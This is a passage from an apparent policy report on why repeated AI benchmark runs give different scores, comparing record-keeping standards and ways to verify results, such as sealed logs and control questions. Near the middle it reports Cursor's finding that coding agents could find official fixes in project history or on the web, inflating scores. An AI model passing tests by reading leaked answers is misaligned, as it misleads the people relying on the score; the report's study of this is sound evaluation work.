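OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said that o3 achieved over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model did much more computation per question. OpenAI's published results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. OpenAI and Epoch AI may therefore have broadly agreed about o3 under ordinary settings, but OpenAI's announcement emphasised the higher figure.

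Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that the scores may differ because OpenAI used a more powerful internal scaffold or more computation. The model itself may also have differed. Epoch AI was not involved in OpenAI's tests, so it could not determine which of these explanations applied.

The gap was even wider for o3-mini. OpenAI reported that the model solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt with a Python tool and high reasoning effort, while Epoch AI got 11% with its scaffold. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a contemporary discussion of the scores, points out that they also varied differently with problem difficulty. In OpenAI's test, o3-mini did almost as well on the hardest problems (28%) as on the whole set, but Epoch AI found a much higher success rate on the easiest ones. Epoch AI's observation was about o3-mini at medium effort, so this doesn't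 prove that OpenAI and Epoch AI used different problems, but Epoch AI listed that as a possible cause.

A new test today wouldn't settle the dispute, because the benchmark has changed and even an exact copy of the original o3 could get a different score. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI announced fixes for errors in 42% of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones.

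The released o3 also scored far lower than an earlier version on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. In December 2024, ARC Prize, which runs the test, measured 76% for "o3-preview" with low compute and 88% with high compute. The Decoder reports that the released o3 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from o3-preview.

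The ARC-AGI result therefore compares two models with nearly the same name. A difference in models also becomes a more plausible explanation for the FrontierMath gap, since OpenAI's 25% score also dates from December and Epoch AI tested the April release. But the ARC-AGI scores don't show how much of either gap came from the model and how much from computation.

### When the test machine runs out of memory

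Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. The company's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the discrepancy to the computers on which the agent works. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's skill.

The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each task that amount but shut the task down as soon as it used more. The official leaderboard's system allowed tasks to exceed the amount briefly, so the two systems tested models under different conditions.

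Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource limits and kept the model, scaffold and tasks the same:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Effect on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Most of the tasks that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway, so preventing those crashes barely changed the score. When agents had more than three times the recommended memory, the crash rate fell by only another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost four. At least two points of that gain must have come from tasks that had not been crashing. The extra memory let agents use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages.

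Memory limits affect some AI models more than others. In one task, the agent has to fit a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large set of data-science tools, which uses up the memory under a tight limit before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. A generous limit removes the advantage of working from scratch, so the limit can change which model scores higher.

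The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. It also noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, perhaps because the API was slower when busy, but did not measure this formally.

The finding also applies to government tests. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 give token budgets for the agents but no memory or processor limits for the machines they worked on. A team that copied every published setting could still get a score several points different from CAISI's on a test like Terminal-Bench.

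### Which causes anyone has established

The next table collects the re-run discrepancies, including some from vendor faults and filters described earlier. Scores are in per cent.

| Model and test | First result | Second result | Cause given | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, ExploitBench | 21.4 (CAISI, 8 July 2026) | 24 (UK AISI and CAISI, 23 July 2026) | None | Unexplained |
| Mythos Preview, ExploitBench | 69 (Lee and Brumley, 2026) | 57.2 (CAISI, July 2026) | None | Unexplained |
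| GPT-5.5, ExploitBench | 34 (Lee and Brumley, 2026) | 40.7 (CAISI, July 2026) | None | Unexplained |
| Opus 4.8, SWE-Bench Verified | 87.1 (CAISI, July 2026) | 81.8 (LayerLens, 2026) | None for this pair | Unexplained |
| o3-mini, FrontierMath | 32 (OpenAI, 2025) | 11 (Epoch AI, 2025) | Scaffold, computation or choice of problems | Suggested |
| o3, FrontierMath | 25 (OpenAI, December 2024) | About 10 (Epoch AI, April 2025) | Computation, scaffold or model version | Suggested |
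| o3, ARC-AGI-1 | 76 and 88 (ARC Prize, December 2024) | 41 and 53 (April 2025) | A different model | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| gpt-oss-120b on Azure, AIME 2025 | 80.0 (Artificial Analysis, August 2025) | 93.3 (Artificial Analysis, 20 August 2025) | Azure ignored the requested reasoning effort | Shown by the fix |
| Claude Fable 5, APEX-SWE | About 65 (Mercor, June 2026) | 54.8 (Mercor, after the July relaunch) | An added cybersecurity filter | Suggested |
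| A Claude model, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Strict resource limits (Anthropic, 2026) | 6 points higher with no limit | Resource limits | Shown by experiment |
| Opus 4.8 Max, SWE-bench Multilingual | Standard setup (Cursor, 2026) | 9.1 points lower in a stricter setup | Access to leaked answers | Largely shown by experiment |
| Qwen3.7 Max, SWE-Bench Verified | 70.6 (LayerLens, June 2026) | 72.8 (LayerLens, June 2026) | None | Could be chance |

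The two Qwen scores are the closest to an ordinary repeat, since LayerLens used the same scaffold both times. The second run solved 11 more of the 500 problems, a difference that could easily be luck. The typical response delay rose from about 0.6 seconds in the first run to 3.9 seconds in the second.

In every case where the cause of the difference is established, the same tester produced both scores. Anthropic could vary the memory limit alone because it controlled everything else. When OpenAI and Epoch AI got different scores, their tests might have differed in the scaffold, the computation, the problems and the model version all at once. Testing every combination of the four would take 16 runs, and Epoch AI had no access to OpenAI's side of any of these differences.

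CAISI took part in both tests of GLM-5.2, so it is better placed to explain that gap than Epoch AI was with o3. A note on the joint page about the attempts, scoring rule and scaffold might be enough to explain it.

### What transcripts can settle

A transcript, or log, records an agent's messages, the commands it ran and the replies it received. When two runs of a test give conflicting scores, an evaluator can start by reading the transcripts for tasks that one run passed and the other failed. The failures may be crashes, refusals, cut-off answers or ordinary mistakes.

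When Epoch AI tested hosts of open models, some hosts rejected requests because it had sent too many, and others returned empty or shortened answers. Epoch AI counted these errors as wrong answers because it wanted to measure the hosts. For its public benchmark scores, it normally clears such errors before it reports a result. The same model on the same host can therefore score higher under the second rule, and the reason would appear only in the logs.

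Evaluators can also learn from logs that a success shouldn't count. Coding benchmarks often use old bugs from public projects, so a model may be able to find the official fix in the project's later history or on the web. The software company Cursor re-ran two such benchmarks after hiding the project history and blocking nearly all internet access. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the score fell by 9.1 points for Opus 4.8 Max, 7.5 points for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, and less than one point for Opus 4.6.

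The newer Claude model's improvement over the older one looked at least eight points larger on the less strict test than on the stricter one, which blocked sources such as the internet. Some of the drop may come from blocking honest uses of the internet, such as reading documentation. A transcript shows whether the agent opened the official fix or a manual. CAISI's SWE-Bench scores raise the same question, since CAISI doesn't say in its reports whether agents could see later project history or use the web.

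ExploitBench's records are the most open of any benchmark CAISI used for its cyber ratings. Lee and Brumley published the transcripts from all the publicly available models and ran an automatic audit for refusals, attempts to read protected files and other problems. Anyone can check whether filters often stopped GPT-5.5 in the creators' tests. If they rarely did, filters can't explain why CAISI's score was higher. Explaining the rest of the gap would require CAISI's logs, which aren't public. Neither CAISI nor the benchmark's creators have published Mythos Preview's transcripts.

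Reading logs is usually only the first step in explaining a difference in scores. Anthropic's error records pointed to the memory limits, but counting the crashes would have given the wrong estimate of their effect, because errors fell by 3.7 points between the strict limit and three times the recommended amount with no clear change in the score. Anthropic had to run the tasks again with other limits to measure that effect. Terminal-Bench later used the same method to set the resources for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and answers that exceed the length limit.

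Transcripts also don't record what happened inside the vendor's system, such as whether the vendor used a quantised model or rewrote the prompt without disclosing it. In the comparison of o3 on ARC-AGI, transcripts would have shown weaker answers, but ARC Prize would still have needed OpenAI to confirm that it had changed the model.

### Agreement that seldom gets published

These cases can't show how often a repeated test gives a different score, because surprising results get news stories or blog posts while a successful repeat may get only a sentence. CAISI, for example, mentions its successful checks on GPQA-Diamond but doesn't publish the pairs of scores. Twelve discrepancies would be alarming in 20 re-tests but not in 2,000, and nobody has published the total number of re-tests.

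Epoch AI offers a rare set of agreements. It compared its own GPQA-Diamond scores with those that developers reported for eight models released before 2026:

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
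| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The developers' scores are higher for six of the eight models, but average only 0.7 points higher across all eight. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another tester that Mistral had endorsed.

Epoch AI's comparison would have missed small exaggerations in the developers' scores. The standard error for GPT-5 was 2.2 points, so its reported score would have had to differ from Epoch AI's by more than four points to count as significant. The comparison also leaves out the chance error in those reported scores. But both sides used the same questions, so the true noise may be smaller than those margins of error suggest.

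GPQA-Diamond is also one of the easiest benchmarks to repeat. It has 198 multiple-choice questions and needs no tools, memory limits or scaffold. Evaluators use different prompts and temperatures, but when Epoch AI varied both on gpt-oss, the scores ranged only from 74% to 80%, about as much as between runs with the same setup. Developers and outside testers may agree much less often on agent benchmarks, which account for most of the unexplained cases above.

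## Proposed standards for recording how a score was produced

Many discrepancies between published scores remain unexplained because the testers published too little about their runs. Since 2025, governments and researchers have proposed several lists of what an evaluator should record. The lists mostly include the same basics, such as the model version and the settings, but none requires a government institute to publish anything.

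### Guidance from governments

CAISI released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as voluntary. They cover choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, and are mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI systems. The comment period closed on 31 March. As of early December, NIST's list of the centre's announcements did not include a final version.

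The draft encourages evaluators to share more than CAISI itself usually does. It advises them to document their settings and "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" (the result on each question), as quoted in Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). It also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 included neither item-level results nor transcripts. This doesn't contradict the draft, which only asks evaluators to consider releasing item-level results, but it shows that a voluntary practice may change little.

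The Network's best-practice document of July 2026 builds on the NIST draft and is written for third-party evaluators. The Network asks them to record the model version, the provider, all relevant settings and the code commit, which identifies the exact version of the evaluation program. They should also keep full logs of the tested model and of any model that graded its answers. If they adjusted prompts or settings, they should note what they tried, what they discarded and why.

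An evaluator could follow most of this advice and still publish little beyond scores, error bars and reasoning effort, because the Network does not ask evaluators to release the logs, only to keep them. The document also does not cover tests of safeguards or agents. Many of its practices apply to agents, but it refers readers elsewhere for guidance on scaffolds and test machines. Evaluators most need guidance on agent benchmarks, which account for most of the unexplained discrepancies.

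The Network suggests that evaluators start by setting aside 20–30% of the items for the final score, so that they don't tune prompts on the questions that count. This would make scores less precise. On GPQA-Diamond, it would leave about 40 to 59 of the 198 questions, and the standard error for a model that answers 90% correctly would rise from about two percentage points to between four and five. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb. The split belongs in the record because a reader would need to know which questions an evaluator used for the final score.

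The American centre can't make any of this compulsory. According to NIST, its mandate is to develop guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further, but only for companies that sign it. As the Network summarises it, Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the score reflects the model and not a flaw in the test), external validity (the result also holds outside the test), and reproducibility. This duty falls on developers and not on the institutes that compare their models, but it could still help the institutes. A company can hardly demonstrate reproducibility without recording its setup, and an institute whose score differed from the company's could ask to see that record.

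NIST's newest draft, SP 2400-801, covers evaluations of uplift, the extra help a person gets from a model. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027. The Network's document leaves these studies out, so the draft could fill a gap. Many uplift studies are randomised trials that compare people using a model with people who have only ordinary tools such as a search engine. If a trial runs for several weeks and specifies the model by an alias instead of a fixed version, early and late participants might get different models. A useful record would therefore need the model version and date for each participant.

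### What the Network's members agreed on

At a 2025 meeting in San Diego, the Network's members agreed, according to UK AISI's summary, that evaluators should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to replicate the results. Evaluators should also describe each evaluation separately, including any elicitation. The members considered report templates an effective way to do this. They also wanted reports to make the main findings clear to non-specialists while keeping the technical detail.

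The members left open what information evaluators should share, how flexible a template should be and what to prioritise when money and staff are short. These open questions limit the value of the agreement because, even if everyone accepts that others should be able to replicate a result, whether they can depends on what the evaluator shares.

Another open question is how to evaluate an AI system, as opposed to a model. A vendor's filter or hidden prompt is part of the system but distorts a test of the model, so readers of either test need to know whether one was present.

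### Formats from researchers

STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports") is a checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The first version, presented in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge, but the team thinks it would be easy to extend to other fields.

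The checklist has 28 criteria, though some are alternatives. For instance, a report on a test with an automatic grader doesn't need to describe human graders. Among other things, the report should give the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and the results under alternative conditions. It should also state what evidence would disprove its conclusions. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the checklist measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A badly designed evaluation could get full marks if its report described the flaws clearly.

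STREAM can also be used to grade model reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three frontier model reports from spring 2025, all published before the checklist existed.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a standard file format for evaluation results and a public database to hold them. Each file records who ran the test, how they accessed the model, the settings, what the score means and, optionally, the individual answers. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results.

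Such a format is useful when published scores for the same model differ. In an older case, Meta's LLaMA 65B had scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, because the two testers had used different programs to run the benchmark. Every Eval Ever stores both scores as valid results and shows the difference in setup beside them.

Batzner and colleagues made several choices that help when a score is disputed. Each run gets its own identifier, so a second run never overwrites the first. If a setting is unknown, the record marks it as missing instead of showing a default value. Nobody can alter a record once the maintainers accept it, and they publish any correction or retraction separately.

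*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a website built on this database. The site combines the results with descriptions of the benchmarks and flags missing information. Its reproducibility check looks for only two settings, temperature and maximum output length. For agents, it also looks for the program that ran the test, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

The team checked about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric against this short list, and 96.5% lacked at least one of the required settings. None of the agent results included both the plan and the limits. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported a score for the same model and benchmark, the outside testers' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none.

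These figures probably overstate how often testers didn't disclose their settings. Many of the records were copied from leaderboards, and a tester may have reported the temperature in a paper that the copying program never read. Anyone who relies on the leaderboard alone is still missing that information, though. Most of the results also predate these schemes, so the gaps don't show that the schemes have failed.

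Reuel and colleagues also found 181 groups of comparable results from more than one organisation, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. The website applies the same threshold to every benchmark without accounting for chance. On a 30-question test, a difference of two correct answers changes the score by 6.7 points, so chance alone can trigger the warning.

Other proposals are narrower. Audit Cards, for instance, describe the circumstances of an evaluation, such as the evaluator's resources and whether anyone reviewed the work independently.

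### The proposals field by field

The next table compares the main fields in four of the proposals. It leaves out the NIST draft, on which the Network based its document, and the EU Code, which sets a goal instead of listing fields. A dash means the proposal's main list of fields doesn't include the item.

| Field | The Network | STREAM | Every Eval Ever | Evaluation Cards' reproducibility check |
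|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity | Version and provider | Exact version | Developer and model name | Model name |
| Date of each run | Timestamps in the logs | – | Timestamp for each result | – |
| Vendor-side prompt | – | – | – | – |
| Safeguards | On or off, and why | Those active in the test | – | – |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, top_p and top_k, with reasons | As part of elicitation | Temperature and others | Temperature |
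| Serving details | Any that are known | – | Hosted API or local software | – |
| Scaffold | Left to other guidance | As part of elicitation | Tools and test environment | Program and plan, for agents |
| Budget and attempts | Reasoning effort and number of trials | Number of runs | Number of samples | Output length, and limits for agents |
| Grader | Scoring settings and the grader's logs | Grading model, process and comparison with other graders | Type, range and direction of the metric | – |
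| Item-level results | Full logs, kept by the evaluator | One example question and answer | Optional file | – |
| Changes to the published report | – | – | Separate corrections and retractions | – |

None of the four proposed standards has a field for the vendor's hidden prompt. Evaluators usually can't see it, but a blank field would at least remind readers that it may exist. An evaluator could also record how it checked for one, such as by asking the vendor or asking the model for today's date.

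Two of the lists omit the date of the run, although it is one of the easiest facts to record. Without the date, readers can make little use of even a frank disclosure like Anthropic's account of its three bugs.

Every Eval Ever is the only proposed standard with a rule for changes after publication. UK AISI and CAISI updated their page on Kimi K3 in August without noting what had changed. The cover of CAISI's GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July, but the report gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so somebody edited it after that date. The edit may have affected only that figure. A two-line change log would show whether any scores had also changed.

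Standard names can also hide information that a re-tester needs. Reuel and colleagues link different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613", so that its results appear together. The first name is an alias and the second is a dated snapshot, so a reader who wants to detect version drift has to go back to the name in the original record.

### A record for two of CAISI's scores

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 has an unusually detailed appendix, which makes it a good test of how complete a record can be. The table below is a provenance record, filled in from that appendix, for two SWE-Bench Verified scores, one for GLM-5.2 and one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also lists who could supply each missing item.

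| Field | GLM-5.2, run by CAISI | GPT-5.5, reached by API |
|---|---|---|
| Score and standard error | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| Model version | 8-bit (FP8) version, downloaded from Hugging Face. Exact revision missing: CAISI | Product name. Snapshot missing: CAISI |
| Access route | CAISI's own cloud servers | A cloud-based API. Name of the service missing: CAISI |
| Date of the run | Missing: CAISI | Missing: CAISI |
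| Vendor's hidden prompt | None | Missing: OpenAI |
| Evaluator's system prompt | Developer-recommended. Wording missing: CAISI | Missing: CAISI |
| Safeguards | Refusals trained into the model | Refusals trained into the model; system-level safeguards disabled. List of what was disabled missing: OpenAI |
| Sampling settings | Developer-recommended. Values missing: CAISI | Missing: CAISI |
| Reasoning effort | Maximum | Missing: CAISI |
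| Serving details | H200, B200 and B300 chips. Inference software missing: CAISI | Missing: OpenAI or the cloud service |
| Scaffold | Inspect's ReAct agent. Version and code commit missing: CAISI | Same as for GLM-5.2 |
| Budget | 500,000 weighted tokens | 500,000 weighted tokens |
| Attempts per task | Missing: CAISI | Missing: CAISI |
| Test machine | Memory limit and internet access missing: CAISI | Same as for GLM-5.2 |
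| Grader | The benchmark's test cases. Treatment of partial fixes unclear: CAISI | Same as for GLM-5.2 |
| Item-level results and logs | Unpublished: CAISI | Unpublished: CAISI |
| Changes to the report | No log: CAISI | No log: CAISI |

CAISI could fill every gap in the GLM-5.2 column. It could also fill most of the gaps in the GPT-5.5 column, because it chose the snapshot name, the settings and the number of attempts itself. Only three require help from OpenAI or the cloud service: the hidden prompt, the serving details and a list of the safeguards that were switched off. A complete record for a closed model therefore requires the vendor's help, but most of the missing information does not.

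The secret access agreements might explain some of the gaps for GPT-5.5, but an agreement with OpenAI probably wouldn't prevent CAISI from publishing the temperature it used for GLM-5.2.

OpenAI may already have a fuller record than the public does. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) lists "confidential sharing of evaluation results" as part of the agreements, to improve safeguards. If CAISI shares its logs as well as its scores, an American developer can check the test of its own model for mistakes. Z.ai has no publicly announced agreement of this kind, so it would have to work from the published appendix.

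An outside team trying to reproduce CAISI's 81.0% for GPT-5.5 would currently have to guess about ten details. If CAISI supplied them, the team could rule out its own settings as the cause of a different score, leaving only chance and differences on OpenAI's side. The team still might not get 81.0%, because OpenAI could have changed the model behind the snapshot's name, and ordinary customers can't switch off its filters.

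This would take little work because CAISI ran its agents in Inspect, and Batzner and colleagues provide a program that converts Inspect's logs into their format. CAISI would still have to add facts that the logs may lack, such as the memory limit and the origin of the weights.

### Comments on the NIST draft

CAISI said when it released AI 800-2 that it did not plan to publish the comments it received, so the public mostly knows those that the senders posted themselves. The most detailed of these is from the Princeton researchers, who praised the draft's structure but argued that it focuses too much on accuracy. They want NIST to treat reliability as an objective in its own right and divide it into four parts:

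- consistency, or whether an agent does the same thing each time;
- robustness, or whether it copes with rephrased instructions and technical faults;
- predictability, or whether it can tell when it is likely to fail;
- safety, or how much harm its failures do.

Across more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 frontier models, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

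Their request for consistency scores is the most relevant to re-tests. Suppose two agents each score 70% on 100 tasks. One always solves the same 70 tasks, while the other has a 70% chance of solving each task. If nothing changes, the first agent will score exactly 70 again, while the second will usually score between 61 and 79. A re-test score of 62 would show that something had changed for the first agent, but it could be luck for the second. A reader can tell the two agents apart only if the evaluator ran each task several times and published the results by task.

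The NIST draft treats the number of attempts as a setting that trades cost against uncertainty. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* recommends making repeated runs a basic requirement and reporting how much the results for each task vary. This seems right for any comparison that others might want to check. The case for the comment's other recommendations is weaker here. Rephrasing the prompts and asking agents how confident they are would greatly help a company decide whether to use a model, but these are additional tests and don't record how an existing score was produced.

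The researchers also found that mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can distort reliability scores more than they distort accuracy scores. When they removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, predictability improved for almost every agent. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. A record should therefore identify the versions of both the benchmark and the model.

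In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights and civil society organisations welcomed NIST's effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible and asked it to expand the work. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that scores increasingly influence certification, regulatory compliance and insurance, and asks NIST to consider readers without technical training. Such readers are unlikely to notice that a report omits the temperature setting, but the omission could affect what they pay for insurance if an insurer sets premiums using a score that nobody can reproduce.

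### Secrecy

One objection to fuller records is that they could help criminals, since a transcript of a successful cyberattack is partly a set of instructions. Another is that they could leak test questions into the training data of later models.

ISED, Canada's innovation ministry, accepts both concerns but still recommends openness as the default. It suggests different levels of detail for three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as other governments, and the model's developer. For a set of dangerous questions, the public would learn how the evaluator built and checked the set and might see some harmless invented examples. McCaslin and colleagues propose something similar for developers, who would leave the hazardous details out of their reports, show them to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body.

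This works less well for government comparisons, because the institute that would normally vouch for a company's test is itself being checked. Another member of the Network could do the checking instead. For example, UK AISI might review CAISI's logs for GLM-5.2 and publish a short statement on whether the settings match the report. That would be better than trusting one government, though outsiders would still have to trust two that work closely together.

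Most fields in the provenance record, such as the date and the temperature, raise neither concern. Even item-level results can be fairly safe if the evaluator publishes only each question's number and whether each model answered it correctly. Readers could then compare two models question by question without learning what the questions were.

Full transcripts are harder to release. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to publish them because they show how an agent reached its answer and whether it broke any rules. But transcripts from a private test such as PortBench would give away the tasks. Evaluators could release transcripts for public benchmarks and show the rest to a reviewer. UK AISI notes that openness and safety are likely to conflict less for public benchmarks, which make up most of the capability tests in CAISI's report.

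### Rigid templates

A form designed for chemistry questions has no box for an agent's memory limit, and one designed for agents has many boxes that don't apply to chemistry tests. ISED also warns that overly rigid approaches may encourage gaming or hold back new methods. For example, a developer that knows which boxes count could fill them all in and still omit an awkward fact that none of them covers.

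Every Eval Ever requires few fields and accepts incomplete records. Evaluators can put anything unusual in a section for additional details, and new versions of the format can add fields without changing old records. This makes contributing easy, but it also lets evaluators omit important settings. Reuel and colleagues display the gaps without giving grades or pass marks, hoping that visibility will be enough to encourage fuller reporting.

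Visibility may motivate a company that wants to look more open than its rivals, but a government institute has no obvious competitor to lose readers to. Requiring a few fields and making the rest optional would probably work better. The required fields could be the model name exactly as the evaluator sent it, the date, the access route, the safeguards, the settings, the budget and the number of attempts. These apply to both chemistry questions and hacking tasks, and an evaluator could write "unknown" where the vendor controls that information.

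### Cost

The Network acknowledges that small evaluators may not have the staff to document everything, and it has not settled which items they should put first. Reuel and colleagues blame extra paperwork for the poor uptake of earlier documentation schemes. They propose collecting the information automatically from files that evaluators already produce.

The cost of an item depends on whether it needs a note or a new experiment. A program can save the temperature, the date and the code commit at almost no expense, but repeated runs can be expensive. GPT-5.5 cost Lee and Brumley about $51 per attempt with the plain scaffold. At that rate, one attempt at each of ExploitBench's 41 bugs would cost about $2,100, and the five attempts per bug that the Princeton researchers use would cost about $10,500. Checking an automatic grader against human experts also means paying for the experts' time.

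A university group with a small budget could reasonably publish a complete record of a single run, labeled as such. This is more useful to a re-tester than five runs with unknown settings, because the re-tester can add runs later but can't recover settings that nobody recorded. The cost argument is much weaker for CAISI and UK AISI, which have far larger budgets and already use software that logs most of what they would need to publish.

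## Ways to let others check a score

A provenance record can look complete and still be wrong. An evaluator might copy down the wrong temperature, leave out an unflattering run, or unknowingly record a model name that the vendor had attached to different weights. Evaluators can guard against some of these errors themselves, but they need the vendor's help to prove what happened inside its system.

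### Sealing the evaluator's records

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing one character of the file changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. Evaluators can use this to prove that they haven't altered their records:

1. Before the test, the evaluator writes down the benchmarks, settings and scoring rule, and publishes the hash of this plan.
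2. During the test, the software saves every request and reply with its time.
3. Straight afterwards, the evaluator posts the hash of the logs to a public register that another organisation runs and that accepts only additions.
4. A reviewer who later receives the logs hashes them again and compares the codes.

CAISI says it chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance. It could have used the first step to support that claim without revealing the private benchmarks. Short files need a random string added before hashing, because otherwise anyone could uncover a sealed score, such as 75.3%, by hashing every possible score.

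The evaluator can also release one task's log without the rest. To allow this, it hashes each log into a short code, then hashes the codes together in pairs, repeating until only one is left (a Merkle tree). For the 489 tasks that CAISI uses from SWE-Bench Verified, this takes nine rounds of pairing. A reviewer then needs the released log and at most nine other codes to confirm that the log belongs to the sealed set.

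Evaluators can do all this at almost no cost and without a vendor's permission. But readers still have to trust them to seal accurate and complete logs. An evaluator could run a test five times and seal only the best run, although a published plan that states the number of runs makes this harder.

### Repeated control questions

A sealed log preserves what the API returned but doesn't show which model produced it. To catch a change of model, an evaluator can send the same few control questions before the benchmark, at intervals during it and afterwards. If the replies change, the benchmark answers from around that time are suspect, and the evaluator can rerun those benchmark questions.

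Control questions sent during the test matter most when a fault is brief. One of Anthropic's bugs affected Opus 4 only from 25 to 28 August 2025, so control questions sent on 20 August and 1 September would not have detected it.

Good control questions get very different replies from different models. *SLICE* (2026) uses requests for random output, because language models are bad at randomness, each in its own consistent way. In its trial with two models, each model's most frequent reply was one the other almost never gave. The replies were real, but the trial only simulated a vendor switching between the models.

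If one reply is enough to identify a model, and a vendor sends a share θ of requests to a different one, the chance that n control questions catch at least one diverted request is

**1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ**

The evaluator needs 29 questions for a 95% chance of detecting the diversion if the vendor diverts 10% of requests, and 373 if it diverts 0.8%. These are best-case figures, because a quantised copy of the same model may give nearly the same replies, and detecting it takes a statistical test on many more replies.

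*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) recommends using a trusted copy of the model to choose the questions and the alarm threshold, then freezing both before the audit. That prevents an auditor from adjusting the threshold to get the desired result. For a closed model, the first batch of replies has to serve as the baseline in place of a trusted copy.

False alarms are also a problem. *CertClaim* (2026) found that existing audits either accuse honest vendors after permitted changes or miss modified versions of the claimed model. *API-TAIL* (2026) did better, with a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on 26 honest services. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The advertised models in these tests had about 30 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek's largest. A false-alarm rate of several per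 cent is too high to justify accusing a vendor of fraud, but a change in the replies is a good reason to pause the test and ask the vendor what happened.

### What a vendor can sign and keep

Vendors could attach a signed statement to every reply. Each statement would contain hashes of the request, the full prompt and the reply, along with the model version, safeguards, precision and time. The vendor would sign it with a private key and publish the matching public key, which anyone could use to check the signature.

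A signature proves who made a statement but doesn't prove that the statement is true. It would still deter fraud, because a vendor couldn't later deny what it had claimed. It would also help with honest mistakes, but only if the software reports what it actually did. For example, Azure ran gpt-oss-120b at medium reasoning effort instead of high. A signed statement would have exposed this error if it was taken from the inference program's own settings, but not if it was copied from the request.

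OpenAI's fingerprints and Anthropic's labels for fallback models partly implement this idea, but they don't include the full configuration. Signing adds little overhead, but vendors would have more work tracking every component that can affect an answer.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a way to test such statements. The vendor publishes a hash of its model and saves about 1 KB of the model's internal numbers per token. An auditor sends requests that look like an ordinary customer's and asks for proof only after the replies arrive, so the vendor can't reserve its best model for the auditor.

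*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) has the vendor commit to a summary of the model's internal activity before seeing the auditor's question. This stops the vendor from answering with one model and then using another to pass the check. The overhead was 18.5% for a single request and at most 2.1% when the server handled 32 at once.

Even a truthful statement doesn't help another team re-test a retired model. A vendor could promise to keep every version with a published government score, along with its setup, for about five years and to run it for researchers on request. Researchers would still have to trust the vendor to restore the right files, unless the vendor had published the files' hashes at the time of the test and ran the files on hardware that can check those hashes.

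Running old models only on request would keep the cost down. If a model needs eight chips at $5 an hour each, keeping it online costs about $350,000 a year, while a three-day re-test costs about $2,900. Large closed models may need more chips.

### Attestation by secure hardware

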